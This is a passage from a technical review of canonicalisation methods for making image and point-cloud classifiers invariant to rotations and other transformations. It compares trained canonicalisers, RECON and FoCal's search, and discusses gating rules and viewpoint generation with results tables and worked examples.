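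The idea goes back at least to 2015, when Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced the spatial transformer, a small network that takes an image, outputs the parameters of a geometric warp and passes the warped image to a classifier. The two networks train together to reduce the classifier's errors. Nothing in this training forces the warps to be consistent, so a spatial transformer might straighten a mug turned by 20 degrees but leave one turned by 70 degrees as it is. Kaba and colleagues therefore consider such networks closer to regularisers, which encourage invariance but don't guarantee it. PointNet, a point-cloud classifier from 2017, introduced a similar alignment network. Kaba and colleagues list results on ModelNet40 for PointNet trained on objects turned about the vertical axis. It scores 85.9% on such objects, but only 19.6% on objects turned in arbitrary directions.

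Their own canonicaliser uses equivariant layers, which guarantee that its estimate turns with the input, whatever the weights are. For C4, it outputs one score for each of the four rotations, and the estimate is the rotation with the highest score. Suppose the upright mug gets the scores (5, 1, 0, 2) for 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Turning the photograph by 90 degrees moves every score along by one place, to (2, 5, 1, 0), so the estimate changes from 0 to 90 degrees.

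The network can be small. For images it has three layers, and the filters in the first are as large as the image, so they respond to its overall shape. A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change which rotation scores highest, which makes the gradient zero. Training therefore uses a straight-through gradient, where the program transforms the image with the top-scoring rotation but computes the gradient as if it had used the smooth softmax probabilities.

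Using 64 rotations instead of four lowered the error on randomly rotated digits from 2.41% to 1.99%. Minimising an energy by gradient descent gave a higher error of 3.35%, because the descent could get stuck in flat regions. Kaba and colleagues also checked whether the classifier had benefited only from being trained on digits in many poses. They kept a trained canonicaliser and replaced its classifier with one trained from scratch. The error was 2.05%, compared with 3.30% for a classifier trained on randomly rotated digits, so most of the benefit came from the poses that the canonicaliser had learned to choose.

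The extra time was small as well. Classifying the ModelNet40 test objects took PointNet 18 seconds alone and 20 seconds with a canonicaliser.

### A prior that pulls the pose back to upright

The classifiers in those experiments could adapt to whatever pose the canonicaliser produced, but a pretrained classifier already works best on images in a particular pose. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, published by Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues in 2023, showed that a canonicaliser can produce other poses. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained classifiers together with a canonicaliser on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the classification loss. The photographs were upright, so the canonicaliser should have left nearly all of them unrotated. But even after training converged, its canonical orientations for the test images were spread evenly over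 the full circle.

A second problem is that an untrained canonicaliser outputs arbitrary rotations, so at the start of training the classifier has to learn from photographs at every angle. A pretrained ResNet50 reached 96.97% accuracy on upright CIFAR10 images after fine-tuning with rotations of up to 10 degrees, but 93.29% after fine-tuning with the canonicaliser.

Mondal and colleagues addressed both problems by adding a term to the loss:

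L = L_task + β · L_prior

L_prior = average over training images x of KL(P_D ‖ P_c(x))

L_task is the usual classification loss. It adapts the classifier and favours canonical forms that the classifier gets right. P_c(x) is the canonicaliser's probability distribution over rotations for image x, and P_D is the distribution of poses in the dataset. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is large when the canonicaliser gives little probability to poses that are common in the data. Mondal and colleagues assume that the training images are already in the right pose, which puts all of P_D on the rotation by 0 degrees. The second term then becomes very simple:

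L_prior = average of -log P_c(0° | x)

An upright photograph adds 2.30 to this loss if the canonicaliser gives 0 degrees a probability of 0.1, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The weight β was 100, so the prior is strict. Even a probability of 0.99 adds 1.0 to the total loss, as much as the classifier adds when it gives the correct class a probability of 0.37.

Training the canonicaliser requires no rotated photographs or pose labels. The network learns to output 0 degrees for upright photographs, and because it is equivariant, it then estimates the correct angle for rotated ones.

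The table shows the results on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. "Rotated" is the average over all eight rotations in C8, including 0 degrees.

| Fine-tuning method | ResNet50, upright (%) | ResNet50, rotated (%) | ViT, upright (%) | ViT, rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotations only | 85.84 | 44.86 | 87.91 | 55.87 |
| Augmentation, any angle | 80.21 | 74.12 | 82.59 | 78.39 |
| Augmentation, C8 | 83.00 | 79.72 | 83.45 | 80.08 |
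| Canonicaliser, task loss only | 78.50 | 77.52 | 80.86 | 80.48 |
| Canonicaliser with prior | 83.44 | 82.09 | 84.27 | 83.61 |

The prior recovers about 5 points on upright images for ResNet50 and 3 for the vision transformer, ViT. Upright accuracy is still 2 to 4 points below ordinary fine-tuning because the canonicaliser rotates some upright photographs. The canonicaliser's lead over C8 augmentation depends on the dataset. On STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes, ResNet50 scored 96.37% on rotated images with the canonicaliser and 96.31% with augmentation. Augmentation was better on upright images. All these classifiers were fine-tuned, so the table doesn't show how much a canonicaliser would help an unchanged network.

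*RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method with a frozen classifier and varied the weight of the prior. On rotated FashionMNIST images, at one learning rate, accuracy rose from 54.75% with a weight of 0.5 to 78.13% with a weight of 100. The classifier alone scored 57.14%, so adding a canonicaliser with a weak prior slightly reduced accuracy.

For continuous rotations, the prior penalises the squared distance between the estimated rotation matrix and the identity matrix, which represents no rotation. On ModelNet40 point clouds under arbitrary 3D rotations, PointNet reached 84.3% accuracy with the prior, compared with 79.6% for a canonicaliser without it. For images, Mondal and colleagues found the continuous version hard to optimise, so all their image results use C4 or C8.

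### Segment Anything with its weights frozen

Mondal and colleagues trained the canonicaliser on the prior loss alone, because backpropagating a task loss through a model as large as SAM (the Segment Anything Model) would take a great deal of computation. They did not use SAM during this training, and its weights stayed fixed.

They tested this on COCO, a set of photographs with outlined objects, and gave SAM a box around each object as a prompt. They also tested it with Mask R-CNN, an older and much smaller segmentation network that needs no prompt. The scores are mean average precision, and "rotated" is the average over the four rotations in C4.

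| Canonicaliser | Mask R-CNN, upright | Mask R-CNN, rotated | SAM, upright | SAM, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.57 | 27.67 | 62.34 | 58.78 |
| 0.2 million parameters | 35.77 | 35.77 | 59.28 | 59.28 |
| 1.9 million parameters | 44.51 | 44.50 | 62.13 | 62.13 |

The larger canonicaliser almost completely removed SAM's weakness on rotated photographs and lowered its score on upright ones by only 0.2 points. It added 0.3% to SAM's 641 million parameters and 7.3% to its inference time. Mask R-CNN had more room to improve, and its score on rotated photographs rose by 17 points.

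The middle row shows why the canonicaliser can't be arbitrarily small. The 0.2-million-parameter version is just as equivariant, but it can't recognise the upright pose in complex photographs reliably enough, so Mask R-CNN lost almost 10 points on upright photographs. Kaba and colleagues found very simple canonicalisers sufficient, but they tested them on digits and single objects, with prediction networks that could adapt.

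*Equivariance in the Era of Large Pretrained Models* (Panigrahi, 2024) points out that a canonicaliser trained on the prior loss alone can be placed in front of any prediction network without retraining the canonicaliser. The prediction network must still perform best on images in the same pose as the canonicaliser's stored training images.

### An ordinary pretrained network as the canonicaliser

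Equivariance restricts what each layer can compute. An equivariant canonicaliser therefore has to be deep to recognise complicated scenes, which makes it slow. It also can't start from the many ordinary networks that others have already trained. Panigrahi and Mondal (2024), in *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance*, replaced it with an ordinary pretrained network. For C4, their method works as follows:

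1. Undo each of the four rotations, which gives four versions of the input.
2. Run a small pretrained network s on all four in parallel. In the classification tests, it outputs 128 numbers for each version.
3. Take the dot product of each output with a fixed random vector.
4. Turn the four results into probabilities with a softmax and keep the most probable rotation.

This is an exhaustive search with a learned energy, namely minus the dot product. The network s needs no special layers, because a search over the whole orbit gives an equivariant estimate for any energy without ties. (The formula in the 2024 paper selects the least probable rotation, but Panigrahi corrects the sign.)

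Training uses the same prior loss as before, which raises the probability of 0 degrees for upright images, and adds a contrastive loss:

L_opt = average over x of Σ s(gᵢ⁻¹·x) · s(gⱼ⁻¹·x), summed over pairs of different rotations

Minimising this pushes the outputs for different poses of an image apart. Without it, the network could give nearly the same output for all four poses, as many classifiers learn to do, and the choice between them would be close to a tie. For classification, Panigrahi and Mondal also fine-tuned the main network. These are the results with ResNet50:

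| Method | CIFAR10, upright (%) | CIFAR10, rotated (%) | STL10, upright (%) | STL10, rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.33 | 69.72 | 98.30 | 88.61 |
| Augmentation, C4 | 95.76 | 94.77 | 98.20 | 95.84 |
| Equivariant canonicaliser | 96.19 | 96.18 | 97.01 | 96.98 |
| Ordinary canonicaliser | 97.16 | 97.16 | 98.04 | 98.04 |

The ordinary canonicaliser comes within 0.3 points of normal fine-tuning on upright images and keeps the same accuracy on rotated ones. With ViT, the gap on upright images is about one point on both datasets.

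For segmentation on COCO, the main networks stayed frozen. The times are for the whole evaluation.

| Network and canonicaliser | Upright | Rotated | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, none | 48.19 | 29.34 | 23 min 53 s |
| Mask R-CNN, equivariant | 46.80 | 46.79 | 27 min 9 s (+13.7%) |
| Mask R-CNN, ordinary | 48.01 | 48.01 | 25 min 35 s (+7.1%) |
| SAM, none | 62.32 | 58.77 | 2 h 28 min 43 s |
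| SAM, equivariant | 62.10 | 62.10 | 2 h 34 min 36 s (+4.0%) |
| SAM, ordinary | 62.30 | 62.30 | 2 h 30 min 42 s (+1.3%) |

The ordinary network took about half as long as the equivariant one with Mask R-CNN and a third as long with SAM, even though it processed four versions of every photograph. The 4.0% for SAM with an equivariant canonicaliser is well below the 7.3% in the 2023 paper, so these percentages depend on the set-up.

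The number of passes grows with the group, so the method suits C4 much better than a fine grid over rotation, scale and shear.

### RECON: finding the usual pose without labels

The prior assumes that similar training images share a pose. If a hospital stored a fifth of its chest scans sideways, the loss would penalise any estimate other than 0 degrees for both the upright and the sideways scans. An equivariant canonicaliser can't estimate 0 degrees for both, because its estimates for upright and sideways versions of the same scan must differ by 90 degrees.

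RECON estimates the usual pose from the data instead. It starts with an autoencoder that separates shape from pose. One part turns the image into a code that doesn't change when the image rotates, a decoder produces an image from this code, and another part estimates the rotation that takes the decoder's image to the input. The decoder's image can have any orientation. If the 7s in a dataset are tilted by up to 30 degrees either way and the decoder produces 7s upside down, the estimated rotations lie between 150 and 210 degrees.

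RECON corrects this offset in three steps:

1. For each training image, find the images with the most similar codes, which for a 7 should mostly be other 7s. Urbano and colleagues used ten neighbours for digits and clothes.
2. Average the neighbours' estimated rotations. In the example, the average is 180 degrees, which is the usual pose of a 7 relative to the drawing.
3. Train a small network to predict this average from the image, so that new inputs need no neighbour search.

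If 7s usually have an estimated rotation of 180 degrees, a new 7 estimated at 200 degrees is 20 degrees past the usual pose, and RECON turns it back by 20. If the images cluster around two opposite poses, a plain average can fall between them, where there are no images. Urbano and colleagues provide a robust average that falls in one of the clusters.

The RECON experiments used frozen classifiers trained only on unrotated data. In the test set, digits 0 to 4 were rotated by up to 60 degrees and digits 5 to 9 by up to 90 degrees. For FashionMNIST, the amount of rotation depended on the type of clothing. The table includes the equivariant baselines from these experiments, which are separate networks trained from scratch on the unrotated images.

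| Method | MNIST (%) | FashionMNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No canonicaliser | 65.11 | 57.14 |
| Autoencoder without the correction | 13.60 | 11.55 |
| Mondal and colleagues' canonicaliser | 94.52 | 79.44 |
| RECON | 90.96 | 81.96 |
| Partially equivariant network | 90.20 | 67.72 |
| Fully equivariant network | 94.59 | 77.94 |
| True rotation undone | 98.14 | 91.11 |

The autoencoder without the correction is barely better than guessing among ten classes, although its canonical forms are consistent. RECON is more accurate than the fully equivariant network on clothes but less accurate on digits. The comparison isn't quite even, because RECON was trained on images with the same range of rotations as the test set, while the equivariant networks were trained only on upright ones. However, Urbano and colleagues chose the settings of the fully equivariant network and of Mondal and colleagues' canonicaliser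 by their test accuracy, which favours those two.

RECON helped much less with molecules rotated in three dimensions, raising a frozen classifier's accuracy from 52.40% to 55.92%, while an equivariant network reached 98.55%. Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary photographs would be difficult too. A rotation moves the whole scene, but the object may fill only a small part of it, and varied backgrounds make it hard to find neighbours that show the same thing.

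Like a canonicaliser trained only on the prior loss, RECON is trained separately from the classifier and can be placed in front of any model that takes the same kind of input. Urbano and colleagues mention another such canonicaliser from 2025, the affine steerable equivariant layer, but it learns from images with known random transformations.

### Trained canonicalisers against FoCal's search

A trained canonicaliser is specific to the kind of data it was trained on, whereas FoCal computes its energy using models trained on internet images. Singhal and colleagues compared FoCal with Mondal and colleagues' canonicalisers, first on the datasets those canonicalisers were trained for. They kept the fine-tuned classifiers and swapped only the canonicaliser. FoCal was more accurate on rotated images in all six combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

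The gap was wider on ImageNet. No canonicaliser had been trained on it, so Singhal and colleagues used the best one trained on a smaller dataset, which for ResNet-50 and ViT was STL10. The table gives accuracy on images with random C8 rotations.

| Classifier | No canonicaliser (%) | Trained canonicaliser (%) | FoCal (%) | True rotation undone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
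| ViT | 58.8 | 60.5 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| CLIP | 67.0 | 69.6 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

With ViT, the trained canonicaliser was almost 11 points behind FoCal and hardly better than using no canonicaliser. It also lowered accuracy on upright images from 79.4% to 63.7%, whereas FoCal lowered it to 72.7%. This is strong evidence that a canonicaliser trained on ten classes transfers poorly to a thousand, but we can infer little from it about how one trained on ImageNet itself would compare.

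The comparison on SAM is fairer, because its canonicaliser was both trained and tested on COCO. The two methods tied at 65.9 mean average precision, though FoCal picked the correct rotation slightly more often (88.9% against 86.8%). FoCal computed its energy by running a diffusion model at ten noise levels for each of four rotations, and the unoptimised program took 0.94 seconds per photograph. The trained canonicaliser reached the same score with one pass through a network of 1.9 million parameters.

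### When training is worth it

Training a small network makes most sense when the transformations form a known group, the input data stay much the same, and there are many predictions to make. A company that scans millions of similar forms, some sideways or upside down, meets all three conditions. For a small group such as C4, an ordinary pretrained network with the prior and contrastive losses is the best first choice, since it was faster and more accurate than the equivariant network.

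The number of predictions needed to make up for the training time depends on which search the trained network would replace. RECON took about seven hours to train for MNIST. TIED, the diffusion search over transformations, averages 0.22 seconds per digit, so RECON would make up its training time after about 115,000 digits, ignoring differences in hardware. Random search with 60 evaluations takes only about a millisecond per digit, so RECON would need at least 25 million digits to break even with it.

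Search is the better choice when the transformation may change from month to month, or when the inputs are as varied as internet photographs and no similarly varied training set is available. It also suits groups, such as perspective distortions, that are too large to enumerate and have no convenient equivariant network.

Data can also drift after training. Panigrahi and Mondal track the share of upright images for which the canonicaliser outputs 0 degrees, and the same measure can help detect drift after deployment. One can run the canonicaliser on a few hundred upright images from each new source, such as a new scanner or type of form. If it rotates a much larger share of them than it did in validation, it needs retraining on images from that source.

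## Leaving aligned inputs alone

A canonicaliser that processes every input will sometimes transform one that was already in the right pose, and this can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The energy may be lowest at a wrong pose, so that an upright mug ends up on its side. Even a successful search can do some damage. A random search over rotation, shear and scale may never try leaving the input unchanged, so its best candidate might be a mug with a three-degree tilt and some blur from interpolation.

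Lindner and colleagues measured this loss by canonicalising the untransformed test inputs of four datasets. The unmodified classifier was much more accurate on these inputs than canonicalisation with the best OOD score. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained with data augmentation.

| Dataset | Canonicalised, best OOD score (%) | Canonicalised, trained energy (%) | Augmented classifier (%) |
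|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| EMNIST | 64.4 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| TU Berlin | 34.0 | 35.0 | 42.4 |
| ModelNet10 | 60.6 | 70.1 | 80.1 |

Lindner and colleagues argue that the loss comes from transforming every input, not from a weakness of the score. They point out that a spatial transformer, which also transforms every input, loses accuracy as well. But the score clearly matters too, since the trained energy did 12 points better on EMNIST, though with a larger search budget.

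### When canonicalising everything pays

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many inputs need help. Let q be the share of transformed inputs, G the accuracy gained on them, and L the accuracy lost on aligned inputs. Canonicalising everything changes overall accuracy by

q·G - (1 - q)·L

This is positive when q is greater than L / (G + L), the break-even share.

In FoCal's ImageNet results, canonicalisation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on upright images from 73.3% to 64.4%, so L is 8.9 points. It raised accuracy under random C8 rotations from 49.0% to 62.4%, but about one in eight of those images had a rotation of 0 degrees. Removing the upright eighth gives (8 × 49.0 - 73.3) / 7 = 45.5% before canonicalisation and (8 × 62.4 - 64.4) / 7 = 62.1% after it. G is therefore 16.6 points, and the break-even share is 8.9 / (16.6 + 8.9), or 35%. The table shows the same calculation for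 the three classifiers that Singhal and colleagues tested.

| Classifier | Loss on upright images (points) | Gain on rotated images (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.9 | 16.6 | 35% |
| ViT | 6.7 | 15.1 | 31% |
| CLIP | 1.9 | 8.2 | 19% |

These break-even shares are high. If 10% of the images are rotated, canonicalising every image lowers overall accuracy by 6.4 points for ResNet-50 and 0.9 points for CLIP. The break-even share is even higher when the canonicaliser is poorly suited to the data. It is 79% for the ViT classifier with a canonicaliser trained on the ten classes of STL10.

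The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake on a rotated image is five times as serious as one on an upright image, G is multiplied by five, and ResNet-50's break-even share falls to about 10%.

### Two gates

Lindner and colleagues expect most real inputs to be close to the training distribution, with only a minority strongly transformed. They therefore add two gates, which are rules for deciding when to leave an input alone. Both use the OOD score S that also serves as the energy:

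- The selection gate canonicalises x only if S(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold that the user sets. Otherwise x goes straight to the network.
- The acceptance gate uses the canonical form only if its score is lower than S(x). Otherwise the network receives x unchanged.

The mug has an energy of 2 when upright and 7 when turned by 90 degrees, and the threshold is 5. The upright mug scores below the threshold, so no search runs. The sideways mug scores above it, so the search runs and finds the upright view, which the acceptance gate accepts because 2 is less than 7.

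The selection gate also saves computation. If the score comes from the classifier's logits or features, a single run gives both the score and the prediction, so an input below the threshold needs no further runs. With a search budget of 60 runs and 10% of inputs above the threshold, the average is about 7 runs per input instead of 60.

The acceptance gate saves no computation, because it can only act after the search. Lindner and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to always including the identity among the candidates. It therefore makes no difference to an exhaustive search of C4 or C8, which already includes the rotation by 0 degrees. FoCal's search included the identity, and ResNet-50 still lost 8.9 points on upright images.

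A stricter acceptance gate requires the score to fall by a minimum amount. Lindner and colleagues divided the scores by their range on the validation set and accepted a canonical form only if its score was at least 0.1 lower. If the validation scores run from 2 to 12, for example, the score has to fall by at least 1. This blocks changes based on small differences, which are more likely to be noise. On the TU Berlin sketches, it improved the trade-off between accuracy on original and transformed inputs, but lowered the highest accuracy attainable on transformed sketches.

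With gating, the system is no longer exactly invariant. If a mug tilted by 10 degrees and an upright one both score below the threshold, the network receives two different images. This does no harm as long as the network classifies both correctly, which a low score is supposed to indicate.

### Choosing the threshold

A very low threshold sends every input to the search, and a very high one sends none. Lindner and colleagues choose a value in between by using held-out validation data, to which they apply the transformations they expect in use. The transformed validation copies keep the labels of their originals, and the method needs no labels for the transformed test data.

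To choose the threshold and minimum fall, one can canonicalise each validation input once and store its score and prediction before and after. The stored values are then enough to evaluate any combination of the two settings quickly, without repeating the search.

The best threshold depends on q, as these made-up accuracies show. The last three columns give the overall accuracy when 5%, 20% or 75% of inputs are transformed.

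| Setting | Original (%) | Transformed (%) | q = 5% | q = 20% | q = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No canonicalisation | 90.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| High threshold | 89.8 | 62.0 | **88.4** | 84.2 | 69.0 |
| Medium threshold | 88.0 | 74.0 | 87.3 | **85.2** | 77.5 |
| Canonicalise everything | 80.0 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 79.6 | **78.5** |

Lindner and colleagues found no datasets with a realistic mixture of transformed and untransformed inputs, so they reported accuracy on each kind separately for a range of thresholds. On EMNIST and ModelNet10, gating preserved most of the accuracy on original inputs and greatly improved accuracy on transformed ones. The improvement was smaller than with canonicalising everything, because the gate missed some transformed inputs. On MNIST, gating also greatly improved accuracy on transformed digits, with a minor loss on the originals.

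The trade-off was more even on TU Berlin, where accuracy fell on the original sketches by about as much as it rose on the transformed ones. A score that works poorly for finding the right pose, as the OOD scores did on this dataset, may well work poorly for detecting that the pose is already right.

The search only needs a score that ranks the poses of one object, but the selection gate applies a single threshold to all inputs, so its scores must be comparable between objects. The gate and the search can use different scores, so if a score works well only in the search, it is worth testing another for the gate.

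### A quick check for upright images

Singhal and colleagues tried another kind of gate in a preliminary experiment. They compared an image's energy with its energies after 90-degree rotations in each direction, and applied a threshold to the difference. This method distinguished upright from non-upright images with 95% accuracy. It requires three energy evaluations, compared with eight for a full C8 search.

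The mug shows why the comparison works. When upright, it has an energy of 2, lower than its two turned versions, which have energies of 7 and 6. In each of the other three C4 poses, at least one turned version has a lower energy than the input. Because the comparison involves only poses from one orbit, anything that raises all their energies equally cancels out.

An accuracy of 95% sounds high, but it can still mean many false alarms when few images are rotated. Suppose the detector is wrong about 5% of upright images and 5% of rotated ones. Out of 10,000 images, it would then send these numbers to the search:

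| Share rotated | Rotated images sent | Upright images sent | Upright share of those sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |

The assumption of equal error rates matters because Singhal and colleagues report only overall accuracy. If one in eight of their test images was upright and all the errors were on upright images, the detector would have been wrong on 40% of them.

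The search may still choose 0 degrees for an upright image, so sending one to it doesn't necessarily do harm. If the search harms the upright images it receives no more often than upright images in general, ResNet-50's loss shrinks to 5% of 8.9 points, or about 0.4. The gain on rotated images shrinks only to 95% of 16.6 points, or 15.8. The break-even share of rotated images then falls from 35% to about 3%.

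That estimate is probably optimistic. The detector and the search use the same energy, so an upright image with a misleading energy is likely to cause errors in both. In the worst case, the classifier would have been right about every upright image that the detector sends to the search, and the search makes it wrong about all of them. The loss is then 5 points and the break-even share is 24%. With only 1% of images rotated, even the optimistic estimate gives a net loss, with about 44 upright images newly misclassified and 16 rotated ones corrected.

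### What a gate cannot fix

A gate can't correct an upside-down 6, because it looks like an ordinary 9, gets a low OOD score and goes straight to the network. The gate does protect upright 6s, which an unconditional search might turn into 9s. Schmidt and Stober left the 9s out of their MNIST experiments because of this ambiguity, so their high accuracies on digits don't include the hardest case.

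RECON, the canonicaliser that finds the usual pose from similar training images, does somewhat better here. Urbano and colleagues show that it gives 6s and 9s different canonical forms, whereas the autoencoder it builds on gives them the same one. This presumably works because people write 6s and 9s slightly differently. The network that corrects the pose is invariant to rotation, so it could not tell a 6 from a 9 that was exactly the same shape rotated by 180 degrees. The 6s and 9s in the experiment were also never more than 90 degrees from upright.

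Some objects have no usual pose, such as a coin on a table or a cell under a microscope. Urbano and colleagues note that the most likely pose is undefined when all poses are equally common. The energy is then nearly flat, and small effects such as blur can decide where its minimum lies. When an input has several separate minima, Lindner and colleagues take whichever one the search finds and rely on the acceptance gate to reject it if the score hasn't fallen. But the gate checks only the score, so it can accept a wrong pose that lowers the score.

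If the training images show such objects at every angle, the selection gate may handle them well, because every angle should score low and the network has learned to deal with them all. A small training set is riskier. If it contains only a few coins, each at an arbitrary angle, a low score may just mean that the input happens to match one of them.

An input can also look unusual for reasons unrelated to its pose. A photograph of an upright mug on an unfamiliar background may score 12, above the threshold of 5, so the selection gate sends it to the search. The acceptance gate can still prevent an error. If the sideways views score 16 and 17, neither improves on 12, so the mug stays upright and the search has only wasted some computation. If a sideways view scores 11.8, only the stricter gate keeps the mug upright.

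Backgrounds also make some gates look better than they are. Lindner and colleagues tested the stricter gate on rotated objects from SI-Score, using ordinary ImageNet photographs as the untransformed inputs, and found a workable trade-off for a vision transformer. But SI-Score's backgrounds are artificial, so a score can separate the two sets without detecting the rotation. Lindner and colleagues caution that the trade-off may be worse on more realistic data.

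A score for the pose alone would avoid this problem. RECON can provide one because it estimates how often objects of a given shape appear in each pose:

s(x) = -log p(pose of x)

p is the estimated distribution of poses for inputs with a similar shape. Suppose the tilt of handwritten 7s is normally distributed around upright with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. A tilt of 20 degrees raises the score by 20² / (2 × 15²) = 0.9 compared with an upright 7, and a tilt of 90 degrees raises it by 18. For coins, p is the same at every angle, so rotating one does not change its score.

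Urbano and colleagues used this score to detect randomly rotated images and molecules, and it did so more reliably than a version without RECON's correction for the usual pose. It also seems well suited to deciding which inputs to canonicalise, though they did not use it that way. The score would depend on RECON recognising similar shapes, which is difficult in photographs with varied backgrounds.

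### Switching to a second model

A gate can also send unusual inputs to a second classifier trained with data augmentation, instead of to a canonicaliser, while the original classifier handles the rest. Lindner and colleagues tried this on EMNIST, choosing between the two classifiers with an OOD score that needed no training. This setup gave a better trade-off than gated canonicalisation with the trained energy, their most accurate energy on this dataset.

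The accuracies of the two options explain the result. On transformed EMNIST characters, the augmented classifier reached 82.1%, compared with 75.6% for canonicalisation with the trained energy. False alarms also do less harm with switching, because the augmented classifier labels 83.2% of original characters correctly, compared with 76.7% after canonicalisation. Switching is also faster, because it runs the second classifier once instead of performing a search.

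Lindner and colleagues conclude that a second model trained on transformed data is generally more effective than canonicalisation. They tested switching only on EMNIST, but the augmented classifiers were also more accurate than canonicalisation on transformed inputs from the other three datasets. Switching is therefore the better method to try first when there are labelled training data, known transformations to expect and enough compute to train a second model. Canonicalisation is more useful when one of these is missing, for example when the network is a large pretrained model whose training data are not available.

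## Undoing changes of viewpoint and lighting, and symmetries of differential equations

A canonicaliser can turn a sideways photograph of a mug upright because the photograph contains everything in the upright view. Rearranging the pixels cannot undo a change of viewpoint, such as walking around the mug, because the photograph lacks the surfaces that were hidden from the camera. The equivariance proof covers only changes with exact inverses, though some of these look as complicated as a change of viewpoint.

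| Change | How to undo it | Exact inverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured light | Divide each colour channel by a number | Yes, apart from rounding and clipping |
| Contrast | Raise each pixel value to the inverse power | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Symmetry of a differential equation | Apply the inverse formula | Yes, wherever the formula is defined |
| Viewpoint | Generate a new view | No |
| Day to night | Generate a relit image | No |

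### Viewpoint

FoCal, which computes its energy with CLIP and a diffusion model, uses a generator in place of the missing inverse. Singhal and colleagues pass the photograph to TRELLIS, which builds a 3D object from a single picture. They render the object from 60 directions, 30 degrees apart, and keep the view with the lowest energy. TRELLIS removes the background, so they classify the view with OV-Seg, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on pictures without backgrounds. The process takes about 13 seconds per image, 45% of which is spent building the object.

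The proof fails here because the candidates depend on the input. TRELLIS builds different objects from a photograph of the mug's front and one of its back, so the two searches have no shared orbit. On their conference poster, Singhal and colleagues guarantee invariance only for invertible transformations.

The first test used Objaverse-LVIS, a collection of 46,207 labelled 3D models. Singhal and colleagues kept 14,789 of them, dropping any that OV-Seg recognised in fewer than 10% of views or for which it had no clearly dominant prediction. They rendered each object from 36 directions and ranked the views by the probability that OV-Seg gave to the correct label. On the worst view of each object, FoCal raised accuracy from 12.0% to 62.0%.

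This way of choosing views flatters the gain. If a view is the classifier's worst out of 36, almost any other view will be an improvement. A follow-up test shows how large this effect is:

| What the classifier receives | Worst view (%) | Best view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One random generated view | 56.2 | 75.3 |
| FoCal's choice | 61.6 | 93.3 |
| Ten random generated views, averaged | 63.7 | 85.1 |
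| FoCal's ten best views, averaged | 71.3 | 93.4 |

Choosing a generated view at random provides about 44 of the 50 points gained on the worst views. FoCal's selection adds about 5 more there, and 18 on the best views. But the filter ensures that OV-Seg recognises every object from at least a few directions, so OV-Seg must be right on nearly all the best views without FoCal. FoCal's 93.3% on those views is therefore probably lower than OV-Seg's accuracy alone.

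The table also shows that FoCal is far from invariant, since its accuracy differs by almost 32 points between the best and worst views.

The second test used CO3D, a set of real videos in which a camera circles an object. Singhal and colleagues chose videos in which OV-Seg gave the correct label a probability above 80% in at least one frame and below a threshold of 30% or 50% in another. They then picked a random frame below the threshold. GPT-4o mini checked whether each frame showed a single, sharp, complete object with an accurate outline, and only about one in seven passed.

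| What the classifier receives | Threshold 30%: accuracy (%) | Threshold 50%: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 5.7 | 28.5 |
| Frame rotated in the plane by a random angle | 38.8 | 46.6 |
| Generated view from one fixed direction | 45.9 | 53.4 |
| FoCal's choice | 49.5 | 55.3 |

FoCal's gains are 43.8 and 26.8 points. In the second row, rotating the photographs by a random angle added 33 points at the stricter threshold, even though this normally makes a photograph harder to classify. This suggests that many of the chosen frames were flukes that any disturbance would fix. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the threshold may pick out such "adversarial" examples. They also note that a rotation in the plane can resemble a step along the camera's path when the camera looks down steeply.

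Choosing the view by its energy, instead of always using the same direction, added 3.6 points (about 54 of 1,504 frames) and 1.9 points (about 35 of 1,865). TRELLIS already does much of the canonicalising, because it was trained on untilted views and tends to build objects upright. When Singhal and colleagues tilted the Objaverse images at random, FoCal beat the fixed direction at every level of difficulty.

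A fairer test would draw frames at random from the camera's path, so that easy views, where FoCal might introduce errors, counted as much as hard ones, where it might correct them.

### Invented evidence

A mug photographed with its handle hidden looks like a tumbler. TRELLIS has to fill in the far side, with or without a handle, and the result can determine the label. The energy may even be lower for a wrong reconstruction. Because it is low for images that clearly match a named class, a tumbler with an invented handle could score better than a plain cylinder.

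Generators make such mistakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe odd holes and protrusions that do not match the input picture in *Dehallu3D*. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) reports that 3D reconstruction models produced nearly the same shape from different samples of pure noise, so the shape must have come from their training. Automatic checks can miss the problem. In the same study, a consistency score was almost perfect for pictures that had no surface in common.

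Research on spatial questions, such as what someone would see after turning left, faces the same risk. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) found that generated views help most when the answer depends on a movement, and that generating them indiscriminately can lower accuracy. *Thinking with Imagination* (2026) trains its view generator on quality-checked examples because a bad view may mislead the model that reasons from it. *Thinking with Novel Views* (2026) adds a separate checker that sends faulty views back to be regenerated, but repeating this after the first round gave no further improvement.

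These results are a good reason to add a check that decides when to run FoCal's viewpoint search. They also suggest limiting the search to questions that can be answered from what a typical object of that kind looks like. A generated view of an object's far side may help establish that the object is a mug, but it can't show whether this particular mug is cracked.

The risk is smaller if the input is already three-dimensional. *CANIS* (2026) generates a stand-in for a 3D shape and aligns the two to find the usual pose. A mistake in the stand-in can still lead to the wrong rotation, but rotating a 3D shape can be undone exactly and adds no new surfaces.

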